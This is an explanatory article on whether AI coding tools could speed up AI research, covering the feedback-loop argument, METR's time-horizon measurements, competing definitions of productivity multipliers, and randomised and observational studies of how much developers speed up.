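# How AI coding tools could speed up AI research

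## How coding tools could speed up the research that improves them

AI coding tools write, complete or correct computer code using a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Programmers of every kind use them, including those who build language models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Improving the tools can therefore shorten the work of making the next improvement. If this effect is strong enough, AI could advance much faster than it would through human effort alone. Some people who study the future of AI see this as a route to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

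The argument has four links:

1. AI speeds up coding, so that a programmer produces more code in an hour.
2. Faster coding raises what an AI researcher achieves, since much of a researcher's work is programming.
3. More research effort yields better algorithms, the methods by which models learn.
4. Better algorithms yield more capable models, and these make better coding tools.

The argument can fail at any link. Programmers may lose the time they save on typing to checking what the tool wrote. Researchers who finish their code sooner may wait just as long for an experiment to run. The easy improvements in algorithms may run out, and a model with higher test scores may be little better at everyday programming. Short of outright failure, each link can also pass on only part of the gain, which makes the strength of the argument a matter of size. Suppose coding fills a quarter of a researcher's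 week and a tool doubles its speed. The researcher saves an eighth of the week, which is worth having but a long way from doubling the research. (The word "productivity" tends to hide such losses, because people use it for lines of code, finished tasks and research results alike.)

### What AI researchers do all week

AI researchers work in a cycle that starts with an idea, for example that a model might learn mathematics faster if its training examples came in a different order. The researcher writes code to reorder the examples and adapts the training program to them. The researcher then trains two small models, one with the old order and one with the new, for some hours or days on specialised chips. After checking for bugs that could explain the results, the researcher decides whether the idea is worth a larger test. Often it is not, and the cycle starts again.

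AI research is done almost entirely in code. A model is a program with many learned numbers, an experiment is a program that adjusts those numbers, and the analysis is usually a program too. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on November 30, 2026, AI agents at AI companies now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

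Experiments use up compute, the computing power that a company has to divide between experiments, the training of new models and the service of its customers. Compute also provides a yardstick for research. When researchers find a method, or a better selection of data, that brings a model to the same capability with less training compute, they have made algorithmic progress. Say that a model needs 10^25 arithmetic operations in training to reach a certain score, and that a year later 2.5 × 10^24 operations are enough. The algorithms have become four times as efficient. Effective compute combines the two quantities:

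effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A company that trains a model with the newer methods and 3 × 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26. The older methods would have needed that many operations to produce an equally capable model.

Coding tools mainly help researchers find more efficient algorithms. At least in the short run, they do much less to help build the chip factories and power stations needed for more computing power. Since AI progress depends on both algorithms and computing power, a faster search for algorithms speeds up only part of it.

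### A loop that runs through human programmers

*The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2021, argued that AI coding tools would raise programmers' output long before they replaced programmers, and that this would help improve the tools themselves. Such tools were still new. OpenAI had a language model for code called Codex, and GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offered Copilot, which used such a model to suggest code as the programmer typed. The writer used Copilot and was answering programmer friends who doubted that language models would affect their jobs any time soon. According to the post, the models already helped the engineers who built them a little, for instance with unfamiliar programming interfaces, so investment in code generation partly produced better tools for improving code generation. The writer wanted every forecast of AI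 progress to include "this shorter loop between deep learning models and programmer productivity".

In 2022 the same writer developed the remark into a scenario in *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*. The post treated the humans who build AI and the AI they use as a single system, which can improve itself well before the AI could do so alone, with humans involved throughout. People debating "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, had mostly asked whether an AI could improve itself without human help. The writer thought the combined system could produce a takeoff lasting months or years, between the sudden and decades-long takeoffs that the two camps in that debate had in mind.

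It matters which people and tools one counts as part of the system. All of humanity with all its resources is a closed system, but asking how fast it improves amounts to asking how fast the world economy grows. All the people who work on code generation form a smaller system, which still relies on outside mathematics and computer science. The post focuses on the smallest case, the employees of one company who use one version of their tool to build the next. They also need outside research, though less of it as the tool incorporates more know-how. They could keep their progress to themselves, and their lead over competitors would grow with each version.

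The writer illustrated the loop with a deliberately modest number. If the current Copilot completed 1% of lines so well that the programmer only had to press a key, development would go about 1.01 times as fast. That includes development of the next Copilot, which would complete a few more lines, and so on. The writer acknowledged that even this estimate was generous, because the completed lines would be the easiest ones, Copilot in 2022 mostly helped people who were new to a language, and a lot of machine-learning work happens outside coding. The writer expected substantial gains only from tools that could advise on the research itself. With such a tool, a researcher would describe a problem with a model's design and get back a published trick that solved it more than half the time.

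The idea predates Copilot. One reader replied that it was central to Eric Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services. In that report, research and development as a whole, including both people and AI products, improves itself without any single self-improving agent.

### Early doubts

Readers of the two posts raised objections that still matter. One was that programmers who work 1.01 times as fast finish the next version faster than the last only if it takes less than 1.01 times as much work, and in most programming each further gain in performance takes more work than the one before. If the next version takes 2% more work, programmers who are 1% faster still need slightly longer than they did for the last one. The writer answered that coding models are a special case because more users supply more data, larger models trained on more data keep getting better, and impressive results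 attract money and published research. Another reader asked why the same reasoning did not apply to compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. The writer replied that compilers do not learn from data and that extra computing power does not improve them. That distinction is fair, but it makes the argument depend less on faster programmers and more on data and investment, both of which might have grown without any loop.

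A reader commenting on the 2021 post also suspected that data mattered more than code. The reader thought any gain from OpenAI's engineers using Codex would be small compared with the benefit of adding a company's own code to the training data. The post's writer conceded that generated code would add nothing useful to that data, but made the more modest claim that the tools would make each round of development "a tiny bit faster", since most development consists of repeatedly cleaning data, training a model and changing its design.

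Another objection was that making programmers more productive doesn't necessarily bring full automation of coding closer in any interesting sense. One reader gave the example of better brain-enhancing drugs, which could make programmers more productive but which nobody would say had that effect. If Codex made programmers vastly more productive, this reader would expect full automation soon, but mainly because the gain would show how good such models could become, and only a little because Codex would help OpenAI's own programmers. A big speed-up measured in later tools would likewise be evidence of how capable the models are. It would also make research faster, but how much faster would need separate evidence.

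Readers of the 2022 post also doubted the conclusion about speed. One argued that humans would limit the pace, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. The same reader thought that useful but limited AI helpers were evidence against a sudden takeoff, because the classic case for one assumes that little changes until machines can think like humans, and that change is then rapid. Helpers far below human level were already speeding up AI development, which to this reader looked more like ordinary economic growth, where more resources produce more progress. Another reader replied that the threshold might still lie ahead.

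### The difference from full recursive self-improvement

This loop differs from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention. AISI calls the growing delegation of research work to AI "AI R&D automation", and uses RSI as the name often given to its end point, where the automation is complete. The coding-tool loop requires only that people work faster, so it can begin much earlier than RSI, and it began in a small way with the first useful tools. It is also limited by the time people spend thinking, deciding and waiting, which would not limit full RSI.

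The boundary is still a matter of degree. In the 2022 scenario, the tools take over harder and harder questions until an AI rewrites its own code. OpenAI is openly moving in that direction. Its post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI has admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026). Specialists disagree about how far the automation can go. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes where participants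 in a July 2025 expert workshop agreed and disagreed.

### From completing lines to working for hours

In 2022 it was reasonable to think that coding tools might soon stop improving, for two reasons that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised in a talk. The first was a shortage of data. Without duplicates, GitHub held about 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Python code, while OpenAI had trained its general model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text. The second was that longer programs are harder to get right. If a model has a constant chance e of making a mistake at each token, its chance of writing a program of n tokens without a mistake is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. At one mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token program would be correct 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token program less than 1% of the time. Kaplan saw a possible solution,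 which was for models to keep reworking bad code until it runs, as human programmers do.

Coding tools have gradually taken over more of the programmer's work. In 2021, Copilot suggested continuations of the code, which the programmer accepted or ignored. From late 2022, chat assistants wrote whole functions on request, but the programmer still had to copy the code into the project, run it and report any errors back. A coding agent does these steps too. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, gives the model tools to open files and run commands, then returns the results so that the model can try again. The agent can therefore fix mistakes in its first draft, provided that a test exposes them.

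This has changed researchers' jobs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used to type everything by hand and refused to use even autocomplete. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Pachocki described managing a group of agents instead and said, "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore."

The usual measure of how far agents have come is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent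 then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simple form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half.

The hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The human used for comparison is more like a new hire than someone who knows the project. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

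METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 and found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. On January 14, when the longest horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Progress outpaced her forecast within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, reported that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The error bars were wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

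METR's update of November 20, 2026 uses longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

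METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing looks more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

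Measurements from inside an AI company are lower. OpenAI published its own on November 18 in a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported for TechRadar, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that agents there finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They do well at checking on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. They therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, far shorter than 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) made the comparison at a stricter 80% success rate and found that extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. Much of the gap probably arises because METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which is seldom true of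 real work.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a likely reason. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, training that rewards success, and this works best where a computer can check the answer immediately. A computer can't do that for the choice of a new research direction. In one of METR's tasks, the models had to design new AI evaluations, which is the work METR's own researchers do, and the staff who scored the designs found none of them useful.

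## What a productivity multiplier measures

A time horizon describes what an agent can do by itself, but the case for faster research depends on how much agents add to the work of the people who use them. Companies usually express this as a multiplier. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff put the productivity gain from its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about four times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company had not explained what the figure meant. If AI helped as much as having everyone work four times as fast, Greenblatt would have cut his median forecast for an "automated coder" from four years away to about 1.3 years. His own rough guess for the multiplier was 1.55.

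### Four meanings of "more productive"

Greenblatt distinguishes four things that people might mean:

- Researcher uplift, which he calls serial labor acceleration. Imagine that everyone at the company worked X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no AI. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would get as much done as it does now with AI.
- Parallel labor acceleration. Imagine that the company had X times as many employees, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company, but no AI. Again, X is the number at which the company would do equally well.
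- Current work acceleration. This is how many times longer last week's work would have taken if the company had done exactly the same work without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI, such as its share of the lines of code.

A tenfold larger staff is worth much less than a tenfold faster one. Research often proceeds in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines what to try next. Someone who works ten times as fast gets through ten steps of thinking and coding in the time that one used to take, but ten people can't begin the second step until somebody has finished the first. They also have to divide up the work and keep one another informed, and some of them will have the same ideas. A simple formula for this loss is

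equivalent speed-up = (growth in staff)^p

where p = 1 would mean no loss at all. In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compared imaginary AI companies of different sizes and speeds. Their comparison roughly assumed p = 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and p = 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. At 0.7, ten times the staff does as much as the original staff working 5 times as fast. At 0.3 it is only twice as fast. Nobody measured these exponents in AI companies, but any value below 1 makes extra people worth less than extra speed.

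Speeding up researchers or adding more of them would not increase the available compute. Greenblatt estimates that even a researcher uplift of four would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

### One week measured four ways

A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers who each work 40 hours a week. Each experiment requires four hours of coding and four hours of other work, such as planning and interpreting the results. Without AI, each researcher completes five experiments a week. A coding agent cuts the coding to one hour, so each experiment takes a total of five hours.

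With the agent, each researcher completes seven experiments in 35 hours. In the remaining five hours, the researcher has the agent build an interactive dashboard for viewing the results, which would have taken 64 hours to build by hand. The dashboard helps the research about as much as an eighth experiment would have. Over the week, the agent writes 90% of the lines of code.

| Measure | Calculation | Multiplier |
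|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | 8 experiments' worth of research instead of 5 | 1.6 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | growth in staff for which growth^0.7 = 1.6 | about 2 |
| Current work acceleration | (7 × 8 + 64) hours by hand, done in 40 | 3 |
| Fraction of code written by AI | 90%, if people's share of one tenth is read as a tenfold gain | 10 |

All four rows describe the same week, and anyone who wanted to make the agent look good could truthfully report that it wrote 90% of the code. That figure doesn't imply a tenfold speedup, because researchers still spend an hour on the code for each experiment, explaining what they want and checking what they get, and they spend as long as before on everything else.

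Shares of code can also mislead because AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, found that ten developers who had worked both with and without AI in METR's early-2025 trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task when they could use it. If an agent does half of the programming but writes twice as many lines as a human would for the same work, its share of the code is 67%. Counting finished tasks is hardly better, because it gives minor and critical tasks equal weight. Anthropic gave the example of a developer who uses Claude for ten pull requests (packages of changes submitted for review) in a day, of which nine are small updates to documentation and one is a critical change to infrastructure.

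A reader commenting on Redwood Research's post considered both current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AI nearly useless, because they ignore how AI changes what work a company chooses to do. The reader preferred the measures based on faster or more numerous staff but found them imperfect too. Without AI, even very fast people would write less code than ordinary people do with it, because coding would still take them a long time compared with their other work. At 1.6 times their normal speed, the invented researchers would need a full 40-hour week to build the dashboard by hand, so they would skip it and run more experiments. Comparing that week with their week using AI requires deciding how much the dashboard is worth.

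### Cheap code and Cadillac tasks

Economists face the same difficulty when they measure the cost of living, because people buy different things once prices change. A note that METR (2026) published in May applies their solution to AI. "Old tasks" are what a person would do in a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" are what the same person does once AI is available, whether or not every task uses it. For either set, the uplift is the time the tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. If people choose their tasks well, then

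uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose AI lets someone finish the old tasks A times as fast. That person could do A times as much of each, so the gain in value is at least A. Now suppose the new tasks would take B times as long without AI. Before AI, the person could have done 1/B as much of each new task in the same day but chose the old tasks. The old tasks must therefore have been worth at least 1/B as much as the new ones, so the gain in value is at most B. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the full proof, which assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

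In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes eight a day instead of four. The uplift is 1.33 on the old tasks and 1.5 on the new ones. If the value of the day is the square root of (documents × pull requests), it rises by a factor of 1.41. These numbers are close together because AI made pull requests only twice as fast. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, and the value rises by a factor of 2.24.

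The gap is largest for what METR's Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks", such as the dashboard, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill show that time saved on such tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app would previously have taken months of work. But the author had built almost none before, which is evidence that their value was small compared with the work involved. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this helps explain why workers say they feel 2 to 10 times as productive while growth in national productivity remains modest.

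According to Kwa, people at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such work still has some value, since people who choose to spend an hour on it presumably expect at least as much from that hour as from an hour of their usual work. If the work takes one hour with AI and would have taken 25 by hand, the result is worth at least 1/25 of what they could have achieved in those 25 hours.

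That lower limit, like METR's ranking, depends on people using their time well. They may misjudge where AI helps them, or may use agents for practice or enjoyment. METR acknowledges that these behaviors could reverse the ranking.

Starting from old tasks does not always avoid the problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), two researchers at Anthropic, estimated that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people used Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, on a standard list of occupational tasks. Claude cut the time for the tasks in their sample by 80%, which makes people five times as fast, and 0.11 × ln(5) is about 0.17. METR objects that each task on the list covers many different jobs. "Prepare reports and memos" includes both a memo that someone gives to Claude because the source material is ready and a memo that needs a week of phone calls.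 A fivefold speed-up on the first memo is weak evidence about the speed-up on the second.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them how much faster they completed tasks with AI. It also asked three questions about the value of their work: how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI.

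The median multiplier was 3 for speed but between 1.4 and 2 for value. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 by March 2027.

The gap between speed and value would be consistent with people spending part of their time on Cadillac tasks, although METR had expected a larger gap. Other answers fit the theory less well. The question about time without AI roughly measures researcher uplift, and the question about copies roughly measures parallel labor acceleration. Extra people are worth less than extra speed, so the number of copies should be higher, but METR did not clearly find this. The answers about the fraction of value should also have been roughly equivalent to those about time, but they differed. Respondents probably had only a loose sense of the quantities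 they were estimating.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. It found participants mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Its own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew of METR's 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points on average, so they may have been more careful, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

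### Estimates from coding transcripts

Researchers can estimate time savings from transcripts of people's sessions with agents instead of relying on those people's impressions. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January. Deng measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, with each period counted once even if several agents were running. For the time without AI, GPT-5 read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful parts. Failed requests and the work of setting up agents added no time to this estimate.

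Dividing the second total by the first gave time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the highest estimate, 11.6, averaged more than two main agents running at once and used Claude Code for over 11 hours on an active day. The person with the lowest, 2.1, rarely ran more than one agent and used it for about an hour and a quarter. Running several agents may therefore save a lot of time, but with seven people it is hard to separate this effect from differences in their work. The extra tasks may also be less valuable.

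Deng regards the results as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain. She had only 34 human estimates to check GPT-5's against. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of these, and usually too high. Staff who estimated their own savings for a few days also gave lower figures than the analysis did. In one sample of eight pull requests, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that the person would not have done without AI.

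The transcripts also leave out everything that people do without an agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours, four times as fast as without AI, and spends another four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 2.5 times. Both effects apply in the invented company. The researchers' code took them 12 hours and would have taken 92 by hand, so an analysis of their transcripts would show time savings of 7.7 times, while the researcher uplift is 1.6.

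Another approach is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can switch to an easier or less useful one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI, the study measured the gain from a better model, not the total gain over working without AI. A script's running time is also easy to measure, and agents already do best on tasks with easily measured results.

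## How much AI tools speed up writing and shipping software

The first step in the argument is that AI speeds up coding. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials, where they randomly assign who may use AI, or for which tasks. They have also run observational studies, which compare what programmers produce before and after they choose to adopt a tool. The results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to more than a doubling of output, and depend heavily on the kind of work, the age of the tools and what the researchers measure.

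### Trials of autocomplete

In 2023, Peng and colleagues published a trial in which programmers wrote an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than the control group, and less experienced programmers gained more, according to the literature review in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). The 55.8% is time saved, so the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast. Giving everyone the same task made the comparison fair. But the task was a small, standard program of a kind that probably appeared many times in Copilot's training data, and it didn't have to fit into a large existing project.

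Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, giving Copilot to a random group of the 4,867 developers as they did their normal jobs. That group completed 26% more tasks. The gain was mainly among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no gain.

The average also hides a lot of noise. An earlier report by the same team estimated that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva count that earlier report among the studies that found no statistically significant change.

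### Experts who slowed down

METR's trial in early 2025 tested the people who had gained least in the field experiments. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 real tasks from their own to-do lists. For each task, chance decided whether the developer could use AI. Most who could chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*

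In a METR study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Willison's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reproduces the five likely causes METR found for the slowdown. First, the developers were overconfident about AI, which presumably led them to use it where it didn't help. Second, they had on average five years' experience of their project and had made 1,500 contributions to it, and AI slowed them down more on issues they knew well. Third, the projects were about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. Fourth, good changes depended heavily on unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have. Fifth, the developers accepted fewer than 44%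 of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected that the tools were also harder to learn than people expect. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the one developer with over 50 hours of practice worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, replied that some earlier trials had found gains among people with no more practice than these participants. He also saw a problem with waiting until everyone is an expert user, because people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at programming without it. The measured speed-up would then grow even if the AI had not improved.

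Sixteen people are a small sample, and a quarter of them did get faster. The result also applies specifically to experts using early-2025 tools to maintain old code they know thoroughly. An AI researcher who writes a new script for each experiment has less existing code to break, so should gain more.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found mostly positive effects on productivity. But positive results were more common where researchers asked for opinions or described tendencies than where they took objective measurements or ran statistical tests, which raises the question of how well people can judge their own speed. The papers used 187 different measures, typically about five each, so the reviewers could compare only the direction of the effects and did not attempt an average. Of the 27 papers that explicitly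 studied productivity, 15 discussed other factors that might have influenced their results. The reviewers counted 44 such factors, but the median paper discussed only one, and 21 of the 44 came from METR's trial.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned readers not to trust them.

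The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. If the estimate for the returning developers is taken at face value, AI went from slowing them down to making them about 1.2 times as fast in less than a year.

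Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to join the study, so METR lost those who expected the most from AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

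Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, three of them take one hour each and the other seven take nine hours each, so all ten take 66 hours instead of 100, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR measures only the other seven, which take 63 hours instead of 70, a saving of only 10%.

Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Some also chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, the same change of habits that produces Cadillac tasks.

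METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it doesn't say by how much. The missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error, but they include the heaviest users of AI. These users matter most for the question of whether AI could speed up AI research, since they are likely to include staff at AI companies.

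### From lines of code to released software

Observational studies avoid this problem, because nobody has to give up AI to take part. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public records of the developers' activity with Microsoft's confidential data on who used Copilot. For other tools, they searched public projects for traces such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

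The study covers three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, as Copilot offered it in 2022. The second is supervised agents, which edit code while the developer watches and approves. The third is autonomous agents, which take a whole task, work on it alone in the cloud and return a pull request.

People tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so any tool would seem to increase their output. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers now use AI privately, with no public sign of it. They compared the two groups for 30 weeks.

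Their main measure was the number of commits, which are small sets of related changes that a developer saves together. In the last ten weeks, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and supervised agents by 109%. The commits that autonomous agents wrote came to another 34% of what the developer used to produce. Adding the three effects gives 2.8 times as many commits as without AI. The same calculation gives very different answers at other stages of the work:

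| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | 1.3 times |

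A release is a numbered version that a project publishes for its users. Autonomous agents cannot publish one themselves, so their column has no figure for releases.

A coding speed-up is an increase in output per hour, which none of these numbers quite measures. Demirer and colleagues could not see how long people worked, and someone who enjoys a new agent may spend more hours programming. Two comparisons suggest that enthusiasm isn't the main explanation for the higher output. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, were more active for a few weeks and then went back to normal. Those who adopted Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more commits, far below the figure for supervised agents.

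The averages also give a lot of weight to occasional programmers. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter, who already made about 20 commits a week. Professional AI researchers and engineers are probably more like the most active developers.

For people who adopted Claude Code as soon as it appeared, the effect declined and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise for autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool kept the same model throughout. Demirer and colleagues infer that better models made the agents more useful, more than practice did. This is evidence for the last step of the argument, that more capable models make better coding tools. It also means the estimates are out of date, because everyone in the sample adopted their tool before the end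 of 2025 and models have improved a lot since.

### Where the gain is lost

Before releasing code, people have to check that it is correct, combine it with other changes, review the pull request and decide that the product is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe this as a chain in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort. How much a gain in code output increases releases depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without more effort at the later stages. The higher the value, the more extra code can make up for scarce effort.

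They estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete figures, since autocomplete helps only with writing lines, and found a value of about 0.25. They also estimated that a 1% increase in what arrives from the stage before raises a stage's output by about 0.75%, as long as the increase is small. With these two values their formula becomes

1/G³ = 0.75/A³ + 0.25

where A is how many times more material arrives from one stage and G is how many times more the next stage produces, if human effort there stays the same.

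Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. Putting A = 3.28 into the formula gives G = 1.54, or 54% more files, close to the 51% in the data. Repeating the step for commits, pull requests, projects and releases gives 9% more releases, compared with 10% in the data. In this model, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster typing alone. If a tool could write unlimited code instantly, the term with A would vanish and files would rise by 59%, but releases would still rise by less than 10%.

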